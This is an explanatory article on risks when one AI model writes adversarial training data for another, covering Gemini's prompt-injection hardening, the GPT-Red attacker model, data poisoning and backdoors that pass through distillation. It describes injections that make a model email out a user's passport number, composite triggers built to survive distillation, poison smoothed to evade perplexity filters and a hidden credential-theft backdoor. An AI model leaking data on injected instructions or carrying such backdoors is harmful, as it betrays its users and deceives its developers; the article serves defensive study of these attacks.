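# Risks when one AI model generates adversarial training data for another

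## How one model comes to write another's adversarial training data

Adversarial training aims to make an AI model harder to misuse. Developers gather inputs meant to make the model misbehave, pair each one with a label or with the behaviour they want instead, and train the model on these pairs. People wrote the inputs by hand at first, but large developers now have another AI model write many of them. The model that writes the examples is the *generator*, the model that trains on them is the *target model*, and the examples are *adversarial training data*.

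The target model learns from whatever the generator produces, so a fault in the generator can become a fault in the target model. Someone may have tampered with the generator, or it may have picked up an unintended bias. Even a generator with neither problem may write thousands of attacks that are variations of only a few. Whether these problems do harm depends a good deal on how the data is made.

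### Google's Gemini pipeline, May 2025

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 language model to resist indirect prompt injections. In this kind of attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the model will read while working for somebody else. The attack works because language models do not cleanly separate instructions they should follow from data they should only read. In a typical case, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction, and Gemini follows it, using its email function to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

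The team first generated thousands of conversations, up to ten turns long, in which an invented user disclosed a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. Each conversation ended with an ordinary request that made Gemini fetch outside content, and the team inserted the attack into that content.

Three methods then searched for injections that worked. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an injection, Gemini's output gives a probability that the attack will succeed, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam Search starts from a plain malicious request and appends random tokens (words or fragments of words), keeping those that raise the probability. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) counts how many edits separate Gemini's response from the function call the attacker wants and keeps the closest candidates, so it needs no probabilities.

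An attacker cannot know in advance what a real user has told the model, so an injection that works in one conversation is of little use. The searches therefore scored each candidate on random batches of 25 to 50 conversations. With only Gemini's final answers to go on, the quantity to minimise is the failure rate:

L(x) = (number of conversations in which injection x fails) / N

Here N is the number of conversations tried, and 1 − L(x) is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If 40 of 100 conversations leak the passport number, the rate is 40%. The judge at this stage applied a mechanical test that counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the right function with the real private data in it, rather than printing the call as text.

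Each of these searches yields only a handful of working injections. Most of the attacks in the training set came from a further step, Linear Generation, in which a model reads earlier successes and rewrites them for new scenarios, many thousands of times. These attacks therefore derive from a much smaller number of originals.

The team also needed a good answer to pair with each successful attack. After the retrieved content, they added a warning not to expose private information. They then generated new answers and discarded those in which the attack still worked. A separate model filtered the rest. It saw the user's request and the answer but not the retrieved content, so answers that made sense only if the first model had obeyed the attacker stood out.

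Finally, the team fine-tuned Gemini on the surviving pairs of poisoned emails and safe replies. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The team also used reinforcement learning, which needed no written answers because the model produces its own and training strengthens the ones that score well.

Shi and colleagues tested the result by running the three searches again from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email function but not the calendar function. The figures are the success rates of the best injection each method found when the attacker was trying to obtain a passport number.

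| Function | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but the falls were very uneven. Attacks built from random tokens almost stopped working. Attacks in fluent language survived much better, and TAP's success rate on the unfamiliar calendar function barely fell. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general capability offset some of the benefit, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow malicious ones better. Putting the warning back at run time cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning alone had already held TAP to 10.8% on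 the older Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection against this attack came from the warning. The warning can also block legitimate requests, since some users want a model to pass on private details to people they trust.

The results were much better on an easier test, which used 1,799 prompts containing old injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. On these, the injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Even the harder test used the same three search methods that had seeded the training data, so it did not measure how Gemini 2.5 would fare against an untried method.

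### Why a model does the writing

People found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but they could not keep up because Gemini's answers vary from run to run and new versions arrive quickly. A hand-written set also covers so few of the possible attacks that a model trained on it may fail on the next one. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a short companion to Shi and colleagues' paper, describes the manual search as slow and inefficient. Shi and colleagues estimate that an attacker using automated search can produce a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for under $10.

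OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), which announced an attacker model of the same name, gives much the same reason: exercises with human testers produce good examples, but not with the volume or variety that training needs. On a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Part of that gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defending model, rather than from skill. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also tried an ordinary GPT-5.5 in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*. It did about as well as the humans with one attempt and no access to the defending model, and much better once it could test drafts on that model. They add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

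### Practice in 2026

Google's searches relied on prompting and trial and error, whereas OpenAI trains the attacking model. In each round of GPT-Red's training, the attacker receives a task, a goal and a place to put its text, such as one search result or one file. It drafts an attack, tries it on a defending model, revises it and submits it. Programs and judge models check that the attack stayed within the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender misbehaves, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. Training then updates both models.

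OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already trained earlier models on attacks from weaker precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The practice continued with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to automatically generated indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. On 1,810 attacks curated by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two measures differ but can be roughly compared. A failure rate of 0.21% per query implies a chance of at most about 3% over 15 attempts, which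 is lower than the 8.5% for the outside attacks. Gray Swan may have picked harder cases, but the gap is also what one would expect if a model becomes most resistant to the attacker it trained against.

Google's later method starts from known attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of them drawn from human testers, automated tests, outside researchers and public disclosures. A tool called Simula expands the entries into synthetic variants, which Google uses to harden Gemini and to retrain its separate detection models. For the detection models, Google splits the variants into training and validation sets. If variants of the same original attack end up in both sets, a model can score well on validation by recognising attacks similar to its training examples.

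Smaller teams can build the attack-generating half of such a pipeline from language models that anyone can download. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used such models for every role in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). A large Qwen3 model wrote the attack ideas and grading rubrics, a small Qwen3 model learned to attack, and other models served as targets and judges. The attacker's average success rate on familiar goals rose from 33.89% to 85%. The researchers left training a defender on these attacks to future work.

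### Poison, backdoors and distillation

*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. Suppose somebody edits a few hundred customer-service examples so that the replies recommend one brand of headphones, and the finished assistant recommends it too. If the assistant does so only when the customer mentions Lisbon, it has a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when its *trigger* is present. Lisbon is the trigger. More generally a trigger is any feature of an input that sets off an unwanted behaviour, whether someone planted it or testers came across it. (Shi and colleagues use the word differently, for the whole injected instruction.)

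Testing a backdoor requires two measurements. The attack success rate is 90% if 90 of 100 messages that mention Lisbon get the recommendation. The *false trigger rate* is 3% if 3 of 100 messages that don't mention Lisbon also get it. A backdoor with a high false trigger rate is easier to notice because the behaviour turns up in ordinary use.

A generator is called a *teacher* when the other model, the *student*, learns to imitate it. This process, distillation, has two forms. In *sampled-text distillation*, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, such as 10,000 of its replies to customers. In *logit distillation*, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 92% and "Sydney" 5% as the next word, the student learns to match both probabilities.

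A student model can be trained on a teacher's sampled text or on its logits. With sampled text, the loss at each position is −log q(t), where t is the token the teacher wrote and q gives the student's probabilities. With logits, the loss is the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), where p gives the teacher's probabilities, and it reaches zero only when p and q agree. Logits therefore also give the student the probabilities of the tokens the teacher didn't write. A developer who rents a generator over the internet usually gets only the text.

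### Three sources of trouble

An outsider may have poisoned the generator. Few teams train every model they use, and NVIDIA's researchers did not make the Qwen3 model that wrote their attack ideas and rubrics. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with Qwen3, but a team that downloads a generator usually can't inspect what went into it, and planted content could reappear in the examples it writes.

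A generator can also have an unwanted trait that nobody planted, such as a political slant or a habit of refusing harmless requests. The trait may be visible in the data it generates. A student model may also pick up the trait from data that has no visible connection to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

A sound generator can still produce too narrow a set of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a few strategies, so they used many defenders. Mistakes in the instructions can also narrow a set. In Padmakumar and colleagues' work, the idea-writing step changed some goals so much that the attacks aimed at the wrong thing and scored zero.

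The filters in the Gemini pipeline address none of these directly. One tests whether the attack worked, and the other tests whether the answer fits the user's request. A slanted answer can still fit the request, and ten thousand near-copies of one attack will all pass the first test if each one works.

The target model's exposure also depends on which part of an example it imitates. When OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 by reinforcement learning on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red supplies the attacks but GPT-5.6 writes its own answers. GPT-Red's traits therefore have fewer ways to pass to GPT-5.6, although a narrow set of attacks does just as much harm. Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by another model is closer to distillation. *CoER* (2026), a defence against injections that adapt to the model, combines the two approaches. A trained attacker supplies the attacks, and a teacher model writes example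 runs for the defender, which are screened for safety, task completion and quality.

Much of the experimental evidence on how faults pass from model to model comes from data other than adversarial training data. Several experiments used ordinary instruction data (everyday requests with helpful answers), and some used only lists of numbers. Applying their results to adversarial training data therefore requires inference. The training step is often the same, which is a good reason to take the results seriously. But adversarial examples contain hostile text on purpose, so a filter cannot simply discard whatever looks malicious. That text is also mostly in the input, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to reproduce only the answer. Poison in the attack may therefore behave quite differently from poison in the safe reply, and experiments on ordinary instructions provide evidence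 mostly about the reply.

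## Why ordinary poison rarely reaches generated data, and an attack built to spread

Poison in one model mostly does not carry over into the answers it generates for training another. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned a series of generators and found very little of the poison in the data they produced.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, on 4,000 or 5,000 question-and-answer examples, of which 2% (about 80 or 100) were poisoned. They then asked the poisoned model ordinary questions and kept its answers as training data for another model. In this scenario, the attacker can tamper with the generator's training data but cannot influence the questions, which the next developer takes from public datasets, real users or paid writers.

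Some of the poison targeted a particular subject, such as by attaching an opinion to Donald Trump, giving the mathematical constant e as 3.14 (it is about 2.718), or recommending OpenAI as the best technology company. The rest planted backdoors, using five published methods. When a trigger appeared, these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, answer negatively or refuse to help.

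Twelve of the 15 backdoors succeeded on more than 85% of triggered inputs to the generator itself. But the *infection rate*, the share of generated examples that contain the poisoned content, was between 0% and 0.45% for all 15. When the researchers taught the false value of e through questions and answers, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests on the generator, but only 0.22% of the generated examples contained the error.

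Liang and colleagues write that infection stayed below 0.1%, but nine of the 21 results for ordinary poison in their own tables are above that figure. The highest is 1.10%, for the false value of e planted as plain text. We also can't conclude much from the low rates for the OpenAI recommendation (0.02% and 0.06%), because that poison hardly worked on the generator either.

### Why so little gets through

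Ordinary questions seldom touch the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues searched about 4.3 million questions for ones that did. In Tulu-3, a general-purpose dataset of 939,343 examples, they found shares of 0.09% and 0.24% in two separate counts. The share was 0.23% in HH-RLHF, a dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless. Among 3.2 million reasoning questions, it rounded to 0.00%, which means fewer than about 160 questions.

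The infection rate follows from these shares:

infection rate = s · a + (1 − s) · b

Here s is the share of questions that relate to the poison, a is the fraction of those questions that get a poisoned answer, and b is the fraction of all other questions that do. For ordinary poison b is close to zero, so the infection rate is roughly s times a. If a developer asks 10,000 questions and 0.24% relate to the poison, at most 24 answers will be poisoned, or 12 if a is one half.

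Since a can't exceed 100%, an attacker gains little by poisoning more of the generator's training data. Liang and colleagues make this point about an attacker who poisons 40% of that data. The limit comes from the questions, which the attacker doesn't choose.

The 1.10% result doesn't fit the simple version of the formula. The false value of e went into a model trained on reasoning questions, where s was practically zero, so nearly all of that 1.10% must come from b. Either the search missed questions whose answers use e, or the error appeared in answers that didn't call for e. The 0.45% for one of the backdoors probably has a similar explanation. Ordinary questions rarely contain a planted trigger, so that figure would be roughly the false trigger rate.

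All of this depends on the questions covering a broad range of topics, but a set of adversarial training data may be narrow. Google's Gemini pipeline built every conversation around private details such as passport numbers. If someone had poisoned the generator on the subject of passports, much of the set would involve that subject, and the infection rate could be a hundred times higher than on Tulu-3. The experiments also covered only answers to questions that somebody else supplied. A generator such as GPT-Red writes the attacks itself, so there is no independent set of questions to keep s low.

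### Poison placed inside ordinary answers

The Virus Infection Attack works by raising b. In ordinary poisoning, the poisoned examples are separate items that discuss the poisoned subject or contain the trigger. The Virus Infection Attack places the poisoned statement inside otherwise normal answers about other things, and the model learns to produce it in answers of any kind. One generated answer explains faint galaxies and breaks off to praise OpenAI. Another is a letter to an estate agent about gardens, with a sentence about Trump in the middle.

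Liang and colleagues tried several versions, which differ in where the statement goes and how smoothly the surrounding text leads into it. The table gives the lowest and highest infection rates.

| Poison | Ordinary attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion about Trump | 0–0.20% | 1.30–85.64% |
| False value of e | 0.22–1.10% | 0.16–62.38% |
| OpenAI recommendation | 0.02–0.06% | 0.36–87.82% |
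| Backdoors | 0–0.45% | 21.97–66.65% |

The very low figures in the right-hand column come from a few versions that failed to spread. Most of the others fall between 20% and 88%. Only 2% of the generator's training data was poisoned, so with a typical version, the poisoned share was at least ten times higher in the generated data.

The modified attack was often less effective on the generator itself. One backdoor that made the generator answer negatively succeeded 100% of the time in its ordinary form and 18.5% in the modified form. In their conference slides, Liang and colleagues describe this as an apparent trade-off between poisoning and infection, but it isn't a strict one. A hybrid of the ordinary and modified attacks reached infection rates of 25% to 79%, and in eight of the ten tests with negative answers or refusals it still succeeded on the generator at least 98% of the time.

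However, a high infection rate for a backdoor doesn't mean that the backdoor itself has spread. The modified attack turns the backdoor into a passage of text, and that text is what turns up in unrelated answers. Liang and colleagues caution that the hybrid does not guarantee a high success rate in the next model. (The next section deals with backdoors under distillation.)

The infection rate also includes answers that state the poisoned content and then retract or soften it. In one generated example, the model gives e as 3.14 and then adds that this is actually the value of pi. A model trained on that example might well learn the correct fact. Some of the political examples follow the opinion with a remark about respecting other views, which softens the opinion but doesn't retract it.

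### What a perplexity filter catches

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A remark about OpenAI in a passage on galaxies should produce a peak in perplexity. Liang and colleagues therefore built a detector that averages perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens and flags any example whose peak passes a threshold.

With a window of three tokens, the detector found 87.2% of the poisoned examples when the poison sat at random places in the answers. It found 45.6% when the researchers chose the places more carefully, and 29.2% when a language model had also smoothed the join with the surrounding text. It wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples in all three cases. A window of seven tokens cut the false alarms to 4.8%, but the detector found only 11.6% of the smoothed examples.

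These tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which makes the detector look more precise than it would be in use. In a set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the three-token version would flag about 666 clean examples. It would also catch 87 of the poisoned examples if they were the crudest kind, but only 29 if they were the smoothest, leaving 71 in the data. A developer with plenty of data could do without the flagged clean examples, so the remaining poison is the bigger problem. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is ineffective against the smoother versions.

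Perplexity is hard to use for filtering adversarial training data. Google's Beam Search attacks contain random tokens, which have extremely high perplexity, so a perplexity filter would probably discard these attacks along with the poison.

The developer of the next model may find the poison more easily by reading the generated data, because the modified attack spreads by making poison common there. The detector examined the generator's training data, where poison was rare. If 20% of the generated answers contain the same odd opinion, someone who reads 20 answers at random has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

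### What happened in the next models

The evidence is thinnest on whether the next model misbehaves. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Liang and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on data generated by the one before, and measured the attack success rate over five generations. The rate for ordinary poison fell significantly after the first model, the only one trained directly on the poisoned data, while the rate for the modified attack held steady and even rose.

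The appendix offers only a chart and three sentences to support the paper's headline claim that the modified attack raises success in later models to about the level of the poisoned generator. An increase is believable, since a model trained on answers that mostly contain a statement will probably repeat it. But the paper documents the infection rates much better than the behaviour they are supposed to cause.

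### How many poisoned examples are enough

Even 24 poisoned answers in 10,000 can be dangerous if a small number is enough to poison the target model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this during *pretraining*, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

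The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

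The result was similar for fine-tuning, the stage at which developers usually add adversarial training data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

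*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It analyses how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a model with a single artificial neuron when a fraction π of one class of training data is poisoned. If the model cannot learn new features, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. This theory explains why small amounts of poison can be effective, but because the required strength still depends on the fraction poisoned, it does not explain why the number of poisoned examples needed should be constant. The supporting experiments used small image classifiers and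 synthetic data.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, notes in its own account that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later experiments have found both higher and lower thresholds. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%.

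A more complicated behaviour needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to send off a user's credentials, without mentioning it, once the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 reached a 90% success rate, even where poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

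The number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine how strong the effect is. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the strength of the hidden preference depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. Later sections cover both papers.

Poison can also wear off. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that later training on a 4-billion-parameter model. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. In *Pretraining Data Can Be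 Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a planted preference kept about 40% of its effect after instruction tuning in a 65-million-parameter model, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Later training therefore has some chance of removing the poison if a developer adds generated data early, but less if that data is added last.

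The next table shows how many questions a developer would have to ask a poisoned generator to collect these numbers of poisoned answers. It compares ordinary poison, at its maximum infection rate of 0.24%, with the modified attack, at 60%.

| Behaviour planted | Poisoned examples | Questions at 0.24% | Questions at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in refusal training (*Sequential Data Poisoning*) | about 90 | 37,500 | 150 |
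| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | about 104,000 | about 420 |
| Hidden theft of credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | about 1,000 | about 417,000 | about 1,700 |

The comparison is rough. The poisoned examples in these three studies pair a trigger with a behaviour. An ordinarily poisoned generator produces such a pair only when a question happens to raise the poisoned subject. The modified attack puts the poison in answers to unrelated questions, which would teach the next model to repeat it everywhere, not only after a trigger.

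Even so, ordinary poison is harmless only in small or medium-sized datasets. A poisoned generator that answered all 939,343 questions in Tulu-3 could produce about 2,250 poisoned answers at the 0.24% ceiling, more than any of the three behaviours required.

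## Backdoors passed on when a student copies a poisoned teacher

A poisoned teacher can pass on a backdoor through answers that look normal, but usually only if the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities, as in logit distillation. Those probabilities can shift towards the planted behaviour while the text stays the same.

### What the probabilities reveal

Suppose someone has trained a teacher to refuse any request that contains three particular common words. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the teacher's answer to a harmless request. "I'm" starts the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".

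| First token | No trigger words | One trigger word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 75.00% | 74.63% | 5.56% |
| "The" | 24.99% | 24.87% | 1.85% |
| "I'm" | 0.01% | 0.50% | 92.59% |

These numbers are based on the assumption that each word multiplies the odds of a refusal by 50. With one word, a refusal is still very rare, but with all three it is almost certain.

If 600 of a developer's prompts contain one of the three trigger words, the teacher will refuse about three of those prompts. The developer may delete those refusals or never notice them, so a student trained on the text has very little to learn from. Logits give a student the teacher's raised probability of refusing on all 600 prompts, including those the teacher answered normally. The student can learn the effect of each word separately, and the effects can add up when a user types all three words.

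In principle, text sampled from the teacher contains the same information as its logits. Averaged over enough samples, the loss on sampled text equals the loss on logits plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Text fails to transmit the backdoor only because the signal is weak and the sample is small, so it can transmit the backdoor if the planted behaviour appears often enough.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured this kind of hidden signal in a real model, though for a preference rather than a backdoor. They trained a small teacher to favour one animal and screened the student's training text for words connected with it. The teacher still ranked such words among its ten most likely next tokens over 100 times as often as the original model did. When they left animal names out of the loss, much less of the preference reached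 the student.

### Rare triggers and common words

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether six existing backdoors survive logit distillation. All six made Llama 2, an older Meta model, answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean copy of Llama 2, using prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions, and then tested the students on 300 harmful requests.

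The backdoors almost vanished in the students. Attack success ranged from 10.3% to 93.3% in the six teachers and from 0.7% to 5.7% in the students. The students of three teachers gave harmful answers no more often with the trigger than without it. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with attack success of 36.7% or less, so they had little to pass on. The sixth is a better test, and attack success there fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

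These triggers were designed to be rare, so Alpaca's instructions hardly ever contained them and the teacher's probabilities carried almost no information about the backdoors. De Muri and colleagues then built a composite trigger from several words that are common individually but rarely occur together. In one test with harmful requests, the attack success rate was 59.9% for a Llama 3 student when the attacker had prepared for three possible datasets. With Llama 2 and Alpaca, the combination used to test the six older backdoors, the rate was 25.3%, still more than four times the highest rate among those six. A different backdoor, which made the model answer in French, reached 62.8% in the Llama 2 student.

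The composite trigger works because the student can learn it from prompts that contain only some of its words. When De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca prompt containing any of the trigger words and then gradually put those prompts back, the backdoor grew stronger. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the words. In two other datasets, the words chosen for the trigger never occurred together, but the backdoor still passed to the student.

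The attacker has to guess what data the developer will use. Words chosen for Alpaca gave a success rate of 23.9% in a Llama 3 student distilled on Alpaca, but only 7.8% when the developer used real ChatGPT conversations and 8.9% with programming tasks. Many developers use the same few public datasets, however, which makes guessing easier.

The developer's training settings also affect how well the attack works on the student. When the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in the student, a higher learning rate raised attack success from 22.9% to 48.2%. The student's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.58, so a developer would have had no obvious reason to avoid the higher rate.

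An ordinary safety test, run without the trigger, could also make the student of a poisoned teacher look safer than it is. Without the trigger, the Llama 3 student of the poisoned teacher answered 1.9% of harmful requests, compared with about 10% for a student of a clean teacher. This is probably because the poisoned teacher's training had included many refusals.

But a basic safety test would have exposed two of the students, because they answered harmful requests even without the trigger. A Qwen student answered 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A Mistral student answered 21.1% without it and 20.7% with it, so it had become less safe in general and had no working backdoor.

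### Four channels compared

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, directly compared sampled text with logits. They trained some teachers to refuse when a trigger appeared and others on the questions and answers of a benchmark, a standard test of ability. They then trained students on either the text or the logits from each teacher, using either lists of numbers that the teacher had continued or ordinary instructions that it had answered. Each of these datasets had 3,000 examples.

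The researchers tested four backdoor triggers, including a composite trigger modelled on De Muri and colleagues' design. The benchmarks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The table gives averages over four student models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

| Measure | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Instructions, text | Instructions, logits |
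|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, composite trigger | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |
| Refusals, all four triggers | 2.2% | 2.1% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 31.0% |
| GPQA score | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |

The composite trigger was designed to survive distillation, and the teachers refused 99% or 100% of requests that contained it. Students trained on text sampled from the teachers refused only 0% to 3% of these requests, so the backdoor didn't transfer through the text. Students trained on the teachers' logits for ordinary instructions refused more often, from 19% in the smallest Qwen student to 85.5% in the larger Gemma student.

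De Muri and colleagues tested logit distillation, not sampled text as Mansurov and colleagues report, so the failure of the six older backdoors is weak evidence about text. The evidence that text blocks the composite trigger comes from Mansurov and colleagues' own experiment, in which most results come from one training run each.

The two studies' results also differ for rare triggers. When students were trained on the teacher's logits for ordinary instructions, Mansurov and colleagues' three rare triggers produced refusals in 6.5% to 46% of cases, well above any rate De Muri and colleagues found for such triggers. The planted behaviours were different, and refusing may be easier to pass on than answering harmful requests. A model may also refuse because a strange string has confused it. In 14 of 60 refusals to rare triggers, the larger Qwen student gave the trigger as the reason, for instance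 by treating it as a typing mistake.

Mansurov and colleagues didn't check whether unrelated strings had the same effect. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?*, with the trigger included in some of the training prompts. One set of Qwen students refused 95% of requests with the real trigger, but also 44% of requests with other meaningless strings of the same length. Some of what looks like an inherited backdoor may therefore be a general tendency to refuse unusual input.

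Another disagreement comes at least partly from how the studies scored refusals. When no training prompt contained the trigger, Sumit and colleagues found that logit distillation passed on practically nothing, but they counted only refusals that began with the teacher's exact sentence. Mansurov and colleagues used a judge model that also recognised paraphrases. Under exact matching, all their students would have scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time.

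### Why benchmark knowledge gets through

Benchmark knowledge passes through sampled text, but the backdoor doesn't. Mansurov and colleagues' explanation is that training on a benchmark seems to change the teacher's answers to all sorts of prompts, while a backdoor is designed to change them only when the trigger appears. The training data contained no benchmark questions, yet students trained on a benchmark-trained teacher's answers to ordinary instructions gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA, the same as students trained on its logits.

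Some of these gains might come from extra training of any kind, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that hadn't trained on the benchmarks. They did this only for the smallest Qwen student.

| Benchmark and data (text only) | Gain with benchmark teacher | Gain with clean teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| GPQA, instructions | 5.1 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
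| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 6.3 | −2.6 | 8.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, instructions | 7.3 | −0.8 | 8.0 |

The control removes more than half of the GPQA gain from number lists, and the remaining 1.5 points are three questions out of 198. Even the 5.1-point gain from instructions is only ten questions, from one run. The teacher had also trained on the GPQA test questions, so any real gain might come from leaked answers rather than better science ability.

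The ARC-Challenge results are stronger because the gains are larger and the teacher hadn't seen the test questions, but they apply mostly to Qwen. The smaller Gemma student, which had plenty of room to improve at 77.8%, gained only 0.3 points from its teacher's answers to instructions. The teachers were trained to answer with a single letter, so the students may also have become better at using that format.

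A student can even inherit more from a teacher's text than from its logits. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked at training examples that a teacher had memorised but that a comparable model, trained without a teacher, had not. The student trained on sampled text inherited 50 of these examples, 2.7 times as many as the student trained on logits. Overall, each student memorised only 0.07% of examples.

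### When the prompts contain the trigger

Training a student on text sampled from the teacher no longer does much to block a backdoor if the developer's prompts contain the trigger. The teacher then displays the planted behaviour in its answers, and the student can copy it.

Sumit and colleagues put a rare trigger into 150 of 3,000 prompts and compared three ways of training a small Qwen student. When the trigger was always in the same position, the student refused 95% of triggered requests after training on the teacher's text and logits, and 62% after training on the text alone. A third student, trained on human-written answers to the clean prompts and the same refusals to the 150 triggered ones, refused only about 10%.

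The second and third students saw the same triggered examples, so the difference came from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns text from a related model more easily than text by people, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. That would explain the difference without a hidden signal in the clean answers. The 150 poisoned examples were enough to make Llama and Gemma students refuse 87% to 93% of triggered requests, even without a teacher.

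Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, used about 10,000 prompts, 2% of which contained a trigger that made the teacher answer harmful requests. The attack succeeded 56.7% of the time in students trained on sampled text and 61.7% of the time in students trained on logits. Results varied by 8 to 10 points between runs, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the two training methods differ.

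The researchers also tested *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher provides probabilities for each token. Attack success rose to 89.2%, even though the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. The backdoor still transferred when the researchers deleted every harmful answer the student produced, so a text filter wouldn't have stopped it.

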